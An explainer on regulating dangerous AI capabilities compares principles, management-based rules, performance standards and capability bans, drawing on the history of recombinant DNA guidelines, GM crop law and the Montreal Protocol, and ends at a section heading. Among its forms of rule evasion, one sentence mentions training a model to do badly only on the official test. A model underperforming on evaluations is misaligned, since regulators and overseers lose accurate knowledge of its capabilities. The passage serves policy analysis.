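# Principles, performance standards or bans: how to regulate dangerous AI capabilities

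## The forms a safety rule can take

Governments can regulate a technology that could do great harm by asking its makers to follow broad principles, requiring them to reach a measured level of safety, or banning it. Legislators now face this choice over frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence. One danger is that an AI model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon by explaining how to obtain, grow and spread a pathogen. A rule against this one danger could take at least five forms, shown here with invented wording and numbers.

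| Form | Example | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary principle | Developers pledge to take care that their models do not help anyone make a biological weapon. | Nothing in law; a company that breaks its word risks only its reputation. |
| Binding duty of care | A developer must take reasonable care to prevent its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. | Carelessness, as a court or regulator judges it, usually afterwards. |
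| Management-based rule | Before release, a developer must assess whether its model could give such help, write a plan to reduce the risk, follow the plan and show its records to an auditor. | A missing or inadequate plan, or failure to follow it. |
| Performance standard | A developer may release a model only if novices who use it complete at most 5% more of a set of harmless laboratory tasks than novices who use a search engine. | Release of a model that fails the test. |
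| Capability prohibition | Nobody may build or possess a model that is able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. | The existence of the model, even if nobody outside the company can reach it. |

Suppose a developer trains a model with dangerous knowledge of biology and adds filters that block every dangerous question. The model could pass the performance standard, and the developer has probably taken reasonable care. But the developer has still broken the capability prohibition, because the model still has the ability behind the filters. A use prohibition, which forbids a stated use of a technology but not the technology itself, would punish only a person who used the model to make a weapon, not the developer.

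### Force, precision and target

Safety rules differ in whether they are binding, how precisely they are worded, and whether they govern a developer's process, the result, or the existence of the technology. People debating AI often merge these three differences into a single contrast between soft principles and hard bans.

A principle can be legally binding. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, but leaves them to identify those hazards. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2018) treats this general duty as a regulation because it counts every legally binding command as one, but excludes voluntary guidelines. Firms that ignore broadly worded requirements can also face consequences. British firms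 missold personal pensions for years while the Securities and Investments Board, then the regulator, took no action. The Board later made them review their past sales, relying on broad requirements that firms know their customers and give them suitable advice. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) recounts that critics accused the Board of applying the law retrospectively, but it had enough political backing to persist.

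A ban can be vague. The capability prohibition in the table does not specify how much help counts as guiding, how little the novice knows, or whether a tester may remove the model's safeguards first. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites a much clearer ban, the 2023 order by Italy's data protection authority blocking ChatGPT, which covered one product in one country and left little to interpret. Performance standards also range from vague to precise. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a workshop of US officials and researchers, compares two versions of a rule about vegetation beside railway track. The loose version requires the railway to stop vegetation from becoming a fire hazard or obstructing visibility, while the tight version requires it to keep vegetation at least three feet from the track.

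"Frontier AI" is hard to define precisely enough for a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies the term to any general-purpose model or system whose performance across a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. Regulators more often use thresholds for computing power, revenue or spending.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work they govern: planning, action or output. Management-based rules govern planning. Technology-based rules dictate the action itself, for instance by requiring a particular device on a chimney. Performance standards govern outputs, including social ones such as pollution and injuries. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an AI example of a technology-based rule, which would require developers to use reinforcement learning from human feedback,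 a method in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training.

It helps to distinguish capability prohibitions from performance standards because a performance standard can give a developer credit for safeguards, such as filters around a model, while a capability prohibition does not. A prohibition could still be seen as a performance standard with the permitted level set at zero, and Coglianese and Crum put bans and mandatory performance levels in the same family of fixed "guardrails".

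A rule can also be precise without requiring a safe outcome. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to evaluate frontier systems for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. This is far more precise than their sample principle that such systems should be safe and secure. Yet a developer could follow the protocol fully, discover that its model gives dangerous help, and still have complied, because the rule governs only the testing.

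Writers on regulation use the labels inconsistently. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) gives "principles-based" as another name for performance-based regulation, and the National Academies found that some professionals call a rule performance-based when it requires only a management programme. Readers of a proposal for a "performance-based" AI law therefore have to check whether it requires anyone to measure a result.

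### When a regulator can measure the result

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice among binding forms depends on how cheaply the government can measure the outcome it cares about, and on how much the regulated firms differ from one another and change over time.

A performance standard works well where results are cheap to measure, since each firm can look for its own cheapest way to meet the target. For example, a monitor in a smokestack can record emissions continuously. Where firms run similar operations with stable technology, the regulator can identify one good method and require every firm to use it. The case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds. The regulator then cannot check the result or choose one method for everybody, but the firms know their own operations well enough to search them for hazards.

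Food safety is one of the cases behind this argument. US inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell ("poke and sniff"), which is bad at finding microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued a rule requiring meat and poultry plants to analyse the hazards at every stage of production. Each plant must identify where it can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and correct and record any breach. Inspectors do not approve the plan in advance, but they may read it, check the records and take samples. Coglianese and Crum cite later research that links such plans to fewer foodborne illnesses and links state pollution-planning laws to lower toxic emissions.

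Coglianese and Lazer describe the gains as potential, because a firm can write an excellent plan and ignore it. Massachusetts' Toxic Use Reduction Act, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to analyse what they use and plan to use less, but does not require them to carry out the plan.

Help with a biological weapon is hard to measure in the way this scheme requires, because the outcome that matters is an attack and regulators cannot wait for attacks to happen. Coglianese and colleagues describe the same problem with nuclear accidents and oil tanker spills, where regulators have to predict performance because they cannot observe it. Participants at their workshop also raised the possibility that design standards suit such cases better, provided the existing technology is known to work.

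AI developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Evaluators might question a model about laboratory work, or compare how novices perform with and without the model's help. The results help determine whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator must apply stronger safeguards or stop. For example, a developer might commit to restricting access to any model that could help a novice produce a known pathogen. A safety framework is a written plan that links such thresholds to tests and safeguards. A law that requires a company to write and follow a safety framework is a management-based rule, even if the framework contains many numbers, as long as the company chooses them.

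*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that criteria based on capability are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance alone does not reveal. Developers also use different baselines when they estimate how much risk a model adds, so two companies could both report a small increase and mean different things by it.

Governments also have not settled what level of safety to demand. In aviation, the recognised figure for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight hour. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and that current AI standards are almost all about process. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that the European Union's AI Act approaches performance through proxies such as accuracy and robustness. Agreed measures exist for some tasks, such as reading medical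 scans, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds none for most human activities.

Frontier developers only partly meet Coglianese and Lazer's condition that firms be alike and stable over time. They are few and build broadly similar models, but their methods change fast. Coglianese and Crum go further and argue that AI as a whole is too varied for uniform design standards or even uniform performance tests. They make an exception for narrow tools such as AI-assisted brakes, which can take the same test as any other brake. They would also accept a specific rule against a well-defined risk, such as a requirement that chatbots offer a crisis line to users who ask about harming themselves. A single dangerous ability in biology is closer to these exceptions than to AI as a whole, so their objection is weaker against a test for that ability than against a general test of AI safety.

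### What precision costs

Even where a precise rule is possible, it may not be worth making. Kaplow (1992), a legal economist, analysed this trade-off in *Rules Versus Standards*. Kaplow uses "rule" for a law whose content the lawmaker fixes before anyone acts, and "standard" for a law whose content a court or regulator decides afterwards, when judging what someone did. A speed limit is a rule, and a law against driving dangerously fast is a standard. A performance standard with a number in it is therefore a rule in Kaplow's terms, despite its name.

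A rule costs more to write, because the lawmaker has to find the right answer in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because every driver, lawyer and judge has to work out the answer for the case in hand. Suppose that a rule costs *W* more to write than a standard, and saves *s* each time someone applies it. Over *n* applications the rule is the cheaper of the two if

*n* × *s* > *W*

If writing a rule takes $10 million of extra research but makes each application $50,000 cheaper, the rule recovers its extra cost after 200 applications. Driving recurs millions of times a day in much the same way, so it makes sense to set a numerical speed limit. Where conduct is rare or varies from case to case, lawmakers do better to state the aim and leave the details to whoever judges the case. People are more likely to obey a law when they can easily find out what it requires, which also favours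 rules.

Critics often complain that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) partly answers this complaint by separating the timing of a law from its level of detail. A more detailed rule distinguishes harmful from harmless conduct better than a crude one, but it has a higher *W*.

For AI, whether a precise rule is worth its cost depends on which conduct the law addresses. A handful of companies release frontier models, perhaps too few times a year to justify an expensive rule about releases, especially if the rule goes out of date and the lawmaker has to pay for the research again. Users ask those models about pathogens far more often, so a precise rule about the answers could quickly justify its cost. But this calculation counts only the costs of writing and applying the law, not the size of the harm. A law whose content is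 decided only after the event is much easier to accept for speeding than for an epidemic.

### Principles without trust

A binding principle can fail because the regulator and firms don't trust each other, a problem that has little to do with cost. Black studied the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, which in 2007 set out how it would rely more on principles and less on detailed rules. Supporters hoped this would reduce "creative compliance", in which a firm obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. For this to work, firms have to trust the regulator to apply the principles predictably, and the regulator has to trust firms to try in good faith to meet them.

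Where that trust is missing, some firms fear a penalty for guessing wrongly, so they treat every piece of guidance as a detailed rule or buy much the same compliance system as their rivals from the same consultants. The promised flexibility then disappears. Others come to see a breach as one more business risk, and ask whether they are likely to get away with something when they should ask whether it is right.

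A regulator that relies on principles must punish some breaches or nobody will take the principles seriously. But heavy punishment leads firms to seek the safety of detailed rules, and a regulator without political support may hardly punish at all. It is also easier to make a reluctant firm install a fire door of a given size than to win an argument about what "a safe system of work" requires. Black calls trust the ultimate paradox of the approach, because principles can help to build trust but do not work unless some already exists.

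None of this means that detailed rules are the remedy. Black points out that regulators with detailed rules can be just as timid, and that firms under such rules also calculate their chances of getting caught. The Financial Services Authority always had some detailed rules, and its handbook still ran to several thousand pages. Principles-based regulation lost much of its appeal after the run on the bank Northern Rock in 2007 and the financial crisis that followed. *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (Black, 2010) traces this decline. Northern Rock is weaker evidence against principles than it may seem, because the parliamentary committee that investigated the collapse criticised how the regulator had run its risk-based supervision, which is a separate matter from how broadly it wrote its rules.

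An AI regulator would start out knowing less about the models than the companies do, and would have good reason to doubt that commercial incentives match the public interest. Schuett and colleagues favour starting with principles for frontier AI, and for these reasons they pair the principles with close oversight.

### Four measures of a rule's results

Rules for technologies as different as refrigerants, crops and AI models can be compared on four measures: how much harm they avoid, how much benefit is lost, how much people evade them and how quickly errors are corrected.

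Harm avoided is the harm that would have occurred without the rule minus the harm that did occur. It is very hard to estimate for rare catastrophes, since most years would pass without one even if there were no rule. Benefit lost is the useful work that the rule stopped or delayed. A model that can explain how a virus infects cells could help a vaccine researcher as well as an attacker, and a capability prohibition would take it away from both.

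Evasion includes secret violations, moving the work to a country without the rule, and creative compliance, such as training a model to do badly only on the official test. Speed of correction is how quickly people notice that a rule is too weak or too strict and change it. A company can rewrite a voluntary pledge quickly, so the pledge is as easy to abandon as it is to improve. A treaty is much harder to abandon, but governments may need years to agree on an amendment, even after the evidence has changed.

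## Genetic engineering since 1973: scientists' own limits and the crop laws that followed

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. The result, called recombinant DNA, let them move genes between species that cannot breed with each other. They usually put the genes into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copies them every time it divides. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, some researchers feared that a bacterium carrying a toxin gene or part of a cancer virus could escape from a laboratory and spread. This fear was speculative. *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental impact statement from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, reported no known case in which the technique had created a hazardous agent.

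Scientists first limited genetic engineering research voluntarily, and NIH then made the limits a condition of its grants. When companies later used the technique on crops, the United States and the European Union both applied binding law, but they disagreed about whether to base regulation on the plant or on the method that produced it.

### From a pause to guidelines

Scientists at a 1973 conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks of genetic engineering. The Academy appointed a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg, and in July 1974 its members published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. These included giving bacteria toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an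 advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The 150 participants included 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out two principles: researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Since nobody could estimate the risks well, they wanted protection to be strict at first and adjusted as knowledge improved.

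NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which it issued on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH (1976) acknowledged in announcing them. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment:

| Level | Estimated risk | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Minimal | Open benches and standard laboratory practice; the public may enter |
| P2 | Low | Limited access during experiments; safety cabinets for work that throws many droplets into the air |
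| P3 | Moderate | A separate area behind controlled doors, with air flowing inwards; all work with open vessels in cabinets |
| P4 | High | A sealed building or zone with air locks, showers, and treatment of air and waste |

Biological containment added a second barrier by requiring researchers to use bacteria, and carriers for the foreign DNA, that survive poorly outside a laboratory. NIH expected most altered bacteria to die out anyway, because genes a bacterium does not need tend to slow its growth. In NIH's example, a new strain starts as 90% of a population but grows 10% more slowly than its natural rival. It falls to one bacterium in a million after 207 generations, or a little over a week if the bacteria divide every hour.

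For the middle of three grades of biological containment, the guidelines required tests to show that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside special laboratory conditions. This was a performance standard in a document that otherwise mostly prescribed equipment and procedures. Researchers could also trade physical containment against biological containment. For example, they could clone unsorted fragments of primate DNA in a P4 laboratory with a strain of this middle grade, or in a P3 laboratory with a strain that had passed further tests in animals. The guidelines ranked primate DNA as riskier than DNA from frogs or insects because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses able to infect people.

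Some experiments were off limits at any level of containment. The Asilomar participants had wanted to defer the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, the cloning of toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. NIH barred all of these, as well as the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment. The bar on cloning toxin genes was close to a ban on a capability, because it forbade making the organism whatever the researcher's purpose. But both groups presented their bars as provisional, to last until knowledge or containment improved.

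### Who had to comply

The guidelines were binding on NIH's own laboratories and those of its grant holders and contractors. NIH could end the funding of anyone who broke them. Other federal agencies soon agreed to impose the same conditions on the research they paid for, but no federal law extended the guidelines to private companies. Most companies chose to comply, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982).

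The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* gives a different account: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies made private laboratories follow the guidelines. Johnson's version is more convincing, because Johnson wrote at the time and a senator introduced a bill in 1980 that would have required people outside the guidelines only to notify the government of their work. Congress did not act on that bill, and it passed none of the dozen bills of the late 1970s, some of which would have licensed laboratories or halted the research.

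Some local governments did legislate. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, persuaded Harvard and MIT to suspend P3 work while a citizens' board studied it. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that let the research resume under standards that Time's *Doomsday* described as only slightly stricter than NIH's. Donald Fredrickson, then NIH's director, feared a patchwork of such laws. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls issuing the guidelines before the environmental review was complete partly to prevent local bans.

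### Relaxing the limits

Fredrickson preferred guidelines to regulations because NIH could change them more easily. He writes that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision, yet the first revision took two and a half years. The molecular biologists who drafted them had taken too little advice from experts on infection, who thought it improbable that K-12, the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could become an epidemic pathogen. NIH had also included no procedure for amending the guidelines, and it then had to get changes past public hearings, government lawyers and environmental groups.

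Meanwhile, researchers grew impatient. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the episode led to questions in the Senate. The following year a Harvard team led by the biochemist Walter Gilbert took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a P4 laboratory in England.

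The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others and added a procedure for continuous revision. By then researchers had done many experiments without harmful effects. NIH scientists had also tested the danger by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus.

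NIH reduced containment for many K-12 experiments in January 1980 and lowered requirements again that November. In July 1981 it exempted work with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies. Two scientists, including David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. NIH's advisory committee discussed their proposal in April 1981, but in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

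The guidelines remain a condition of NIH awards. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a broader policy for research involving biohazards. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* invited comments on the draft until 19 October.

### How much credit self-regulation deserves

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calls Asilomar a widely cited example of good governance under uncertainty. Scientists raised the alarm before any accident, even though this set back some of their own work. Berg later recalled that academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause. Research resumed within months, and the National Library of Medicine records no new epidemic pathogen created by accident in three decades of such research.

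However, scientists relied on promises alone for only about two years. By 1976, Fredrickson writes, the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". After that, researchers who broke NIH's rules risked losing their grants, so a biologist with no other funding had a strong reason to obey, even though NIH called the rules guidelines. AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, and no comparable funder enforces their voluntary commitments.

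The pause also took place under unusually favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of the people in them knew one another. The organisers kept the discussion to technical questions of safety, on which experts could agree. Vermeer credits the small community and its shared norms for the pause's success, which he contrasts with the later failure to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies. A pause of a few months is much easier to keep than an open-ended one, particularly when everyone expects the research to resume.

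Nobody can say how much harm the guidelines prevented, because the feared organism never appeared. After NIH exempted most K-12 experiments in 1981, researchers did them in large numbers without causing an epidemic, so the strict containment of 1976 probably prevented little harm from that kind of work. Those experiments don't show whether it was wise to bar work with dangerous pathogens, because that work stayed under tighter control.

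The early strictness could still have been reasonable, given how little anyone knew. It delayed useful research by a couple of years, but the harm from rules that were too lax might have been irreversible. NIH deserves more credit for how it revised the guidelines after 1979, when it had both a procedure for changing them and evidence to act on.

### Crops: the product or the process

Genetically modified crops raised different questions, because farmers release them into the environment on purpose and people eat them. In June 1986 the White House concluded in the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology that existing laws were enough. The Department of Agriculture would handle risks to other plants, the Environmental Protection Agency would handle pesticides, including those a plant makes itself, and the FDA would handle food. Regulators were to judge a product by its characteristics,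 not by how it was made. In 1992 the FDA applied this principle and decided that most foods from modified plants needed no special approval, though it invited companies to consult it before selling them.

The European Community, the EU's forerunner, based its rules on how an organism was made, whatever its new trait. A 1990 directive required anyone who wanted to grow or sell a genetically modified organism to first get an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The EU replaced it with a stricter directive in 2001, which kept this requirement. A maize plant conventionally bred to tolerate a herbicide does not need this authorisation, but one that gets the same tolerance from an inserted gene does. The European rules therefore put much more of the burden of proof on the maker.

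American practice did not fully follow the principle. Because of a gap in old statutes, regulation in the United States also depended on how a plant was made. The Department of Agriculture relied on its powers over plant pests, so it mainly regulated plants whose developers had used DNA from a pest, such as the soil bacterium that many laboratories use to carry genes into plant cells. In 2011 it told the lawn-care company Scotts that it had no authority over a herbicide-tolerant bluegrass, because the company had used no pest DNA and had shot the genes into the plant on metal particles. A similar grass made with the bacterium would have needed clearance.

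In Europe the law required decisions that governments did not want to make. After October 1998 the EU stopped approving modified crops. Public trust in food regulators was low after the mad cow epidemic, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. Officials maintained this moratorium without any law imposing it, by leaving applications undecided until May 2004, when the Commission approved a modified sweetcorn for import as food.

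The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's treatment of genetically modified crops, and a WTO panel reported in September 2006. The panel found that the EU had caused "undue delay" in applying its own approval law, both through a general moratorium and in its handling of 24 of 27 products. It also found that bans by six member states on crops the EU had already approved lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether modified crops are safe, or on whether a country may require approval before sale.

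### What the two systems produced

American regulators had cleared 96 modified crop varieties for unrestricted growing by September 2013, according to the Department of Agriculture. More than 90% of US maize, soya and cotton now comes from modified seed. The EU has approved only one modified farm crop for growing since 1998, a potato for industrial starch, and an EU court annulled that approval in 2013. European farmers still grow one older modified crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON810. In 2019 they planted about 112,000 hectares of it, nearly all in Spain, while American farmers planted 71.5 million hectares of modified crops. The 2019 figures come from ISAAA, which promotes agricultural biotechnology.

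The WTO ruling did little to change this. In 2001 the seed company Pioneer applied to sell 1507, an insect-resistant maize, for growing in Europe. The EU's food safety authority assessed it favourably, and in 2013 a court held that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. The EU still did not approve it. In 2015 the EU gave member states the right to refuse cultivation on grounds other than safety, and seventeen countries and parts of two others used that right. European livestock farmers continued to depend on imported soya, most of it genetically modified.

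In 2010 the European Commission summarised 25 years of research by more than 500 independent groups and concluded that modified organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale endangered human health more than conventional ones. Europe's stricter system therefore probably prevented little or no harm to health from those crops. The reviews could not assess crops that nobody developed, or that companies dropped because they expected difficulty getting them past regulators.

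Critics of the American system have better evidence of harm to farming than to health. US farmers sprayed the weedkiller glyphosate year after year on crops that tolerate it, and weeds evolved resistance across much of the country. The National Academies called this a major agricultural problem. The Department of Agriculture reviewed whether a plant was itself a pest, so its review was poorly suited to preventing damage from how farmers would use the plant.

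The StarLink case exposed another weakness, the reliance on farmers and grain dealers to keep two kinds of maize apart. The Environmental Protection Agency had allowed this insect-resistant maize only as animal feed, because it could not rule out that people would be allergic to it. Farmers and grain dealers did not keep it separate, and in 2000 campaigners found it in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that the maize had caused them.

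Estimates of what Europe gave up vary with their assumptions. Park and colleagues calculated in 2011 that European farmers could earn between €443 million and €929 million more a year if they grew modified crops wherever these offered an advantage. That would matter to the farmers concerned, but it is well under 1% of the value of EU farm output. Kovak and colleagues estimated in 2022 that wide adoption in Europe would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, or 7.5% of EU agricultural emissions. Most of the reduction would come from higher yields in Europe, which would ease the pressure to clear land elsewhere.

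The main dispute is over how much modified crops raise yields. Klümper and Qaim combined 147 studies from around the world in 2014 and found that modified crops raised yields by 22% on average and cut pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries, where insects destroy more of the harvest. The National Academies found no sign in national US data that modified crops had made yields rise faster than before. The lower estimates of Europe's loss are therefore safer to use, at least for existing crops. The loss from discouraging new crops could be much larger, but it is very hard to measure.

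### Gene editing and Europe's new rules

Gene editing created another difficulty for the European law. Techniques such as CRISPR can change a few letters of a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding a gene from another species. The 2001 directive exempts older methods of causing mutations, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful plants. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exemption does not cover methods developed mostly after the directive. As a result, a plant with one deliberate change needed full authorisation even though plants with many random mutations were exempt.

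The ruling was also difficult to enforce. Laboratories often cannot tell whether a small change in a plant's DNA came from an editing tool, radiation or natural mutation, so inspectors could not reliably detect illegal imports by testing the grain. Partly for this reason, the Commission concluded in a 2021 study that the existing law was unfit for these plants, and it proposed a new law in 2023.

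The EU adopted that law on 17 June 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant must stay within limits on the size and number of its genetic changes, and an authority must confirm this before anyone releases or sells it. The plant is then exempt from the rules for genetically modified organisms. Those rules still apply to all other edited plants, which make up category 2, and to plants with genes from species they cannot breed with.

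This moves Europe some way towards judging the product, though technique still determines who needs an authority's confirmation. Traits matter too, because an edited plant cannot enter category 1 if its developer intended it to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide. The European Parliament and Council justify the herbicide exclusion by the danger of resistant weeds and heavier spraying, the harm that American regulators had failed to prevent. They accept that this danger exists "regardless of the breeding technique", but the restriction does not cover conventionally bred plants with the same tolerance.

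Opponents object mainly to the loss of information. Luigi Tozzi of the campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe told AgNavigator (*EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules*, 2026) that the law would create "invisible and undetectable" plants without labels or tracing. Seed will still carry a label, so farmers can avoid edited varieties, but food from category 1 plants will not carry one. Campaigners also expect contamination of organic crops and fear that patents will strengthen the large seed companies. These last complaints concern choice and market power, so better safety evidence would not answer them, but labels and patent rules could address them without a ban on the plants.

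According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but developers cannot use the new route until it applies on 17 July 2028. Until then, the old rules cover edited plants. The Commission must first adopt further rules on what applicants have to submit and how authorities will check it. The regulation will apply almost ten years after the court's ruling, whereas NIH took two and a half years over its first revision.

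## Ozone-depleting substances since 1974: from early national bans to a global phase-out

The ozone layer, in the stratosphere roughly 15 to 35 kilometres above the ground, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that destroy ozone. Refrigerator makers began using them in the 1930s because they neither burn nor poison people, unlike the ammonia and sulphur dioxide in earlier machines. By the early 1970s other manufacturers were using them to propel sprays, make foam and clean electronics.

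Some governments began by banning CFCs in spray cans. Later, governments signed a treaty that set no limits, and they did not agree to cap the total supply until 1987. They then lowered the cap almost to zero.

### Spray cans first

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so the gases drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits off a chlorine atom, which attacks ozone in two steps:

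Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can repeat the cycle and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. But CFCs last for decades, so if governments waited for proof, the damage would continue long after production stopped.

Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and many consumers switched to other products before any law required it. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in all but essential sprays, such as asthma inhalers. This use prohibition was fairly painless because pump sprays and butane-propelled cans were cheaper. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans. The European Community required only a 30% cut in CFC use in aerosols and a freeze on CFC production capacity.

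The American ban almost eliminated CFCs from the country's spray cans. But chlorine from a refrigerator does the same damage as chlorine from a deodorant, and the other uses of CFCs kept growing. Car makers fitted more air conditioners, builders used more insulating foam, and electronics firms cleaned more circuit boards with CFC-113. World production of the two most common types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, fell after 1974 but was back near its old peak by 1987.

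### A treaty without limits

International negotiations began in 1981 and soon stalled because each side proposed the rule it already had. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in sprays. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its companies little because they had spare capacity. Neither proposal would have stopped growth in other uses of CFCs for long.

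The governments settled for the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which obliged them to cooperate on research, monitoring and data exchange. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes that the Convention did not require anyone to use less of the chemicals, but it set up a procedure for adding a protocol that could.

Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted such a decline. Other scientists soon confirmed the "ozone hole" from satellite data but disagreed about its cause. Some blamed chlorine, and others blamed winds or the solar cycle.

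### How the Montreal Protocol counts

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It listed five CFCs and three halons, which are related gases used in fire extinguishers. Each country had to freeze its use of the CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989 and halve it by 1998. Halons faced only a freeze. The parties then tightened the schedule for CFCs twice in five years:

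| Meeting | Required cut in CFCs from the 1986 level, richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from 1993, 50% from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 |

The Protocol limits what it calls consumption, which a government can work out from factory and customs records without checking a single refrigerator. For each substance *i* in a group, a country adds production (*P*) to imports (*M*), subtracts exports (*X*), and multiplies the result by a weight (*w*):

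consumption = Σ *wᵢ* × (*Pᵢ* + *Mᵢ* − *Xᵢ*)

The weight is the substance's ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage one tonne of it does relative to one tonne of CFC-11. CFC-11 has a weight of 1, CFC-113 has 0.8, and halon 1301 has 10. The five CFCs form one group and the halons another, and a country cannot offset excess use in one group with savings in the other.

Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11, exports 200 tonnes of it and imports 500 tonnes of CFC-113. Its consumption is

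1 × (1,000 − 200) + 0.8 × 500 = 1,200 weighted tonnes

If that was also its 1986 level, a 50% cut leaves it 600. The country could reach 600 by giving up CFC-113 completely and using 200 tonnes less CFC-11. It could also keep all its CFC-113 and cut CFC-11 from 800 tonnes to 200, or choose any mixture in between. The benefit to the atmosphere is about the same in each case, so the negotiators did not need to decide whether circuit boards mattered more than car air conditioning.

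For most of its history, the phase-out was a shrinking cap, though people usually call it a ban. In the general terms of safety regulation, it was a performance standard applied to countries. Each government decided how to divide its allowance. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave producers and importers tradable permits based on their 1986 business, and from 1990 Congress taxed each chemical by weight. CFCs became scarce and expensive, so firms with cheap alternatives gave them up first. Many electronics companies switched to water or citrus-based cleaners, and some found that they did not need to clean circuit boards if they used a different solder. Car makers needed several more years to redesign their air conditioners.

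Even a cap of zero limits only new supply, so owners could keep their old refrigerators and refill them with recycled gas. Airliners still carry halon 1301 to fight engine and cargo fires, and governments were discussing how to replace it as late as July 2026, more than thirty years after richer countries stopped making it.

### Bringing in the rest of the world

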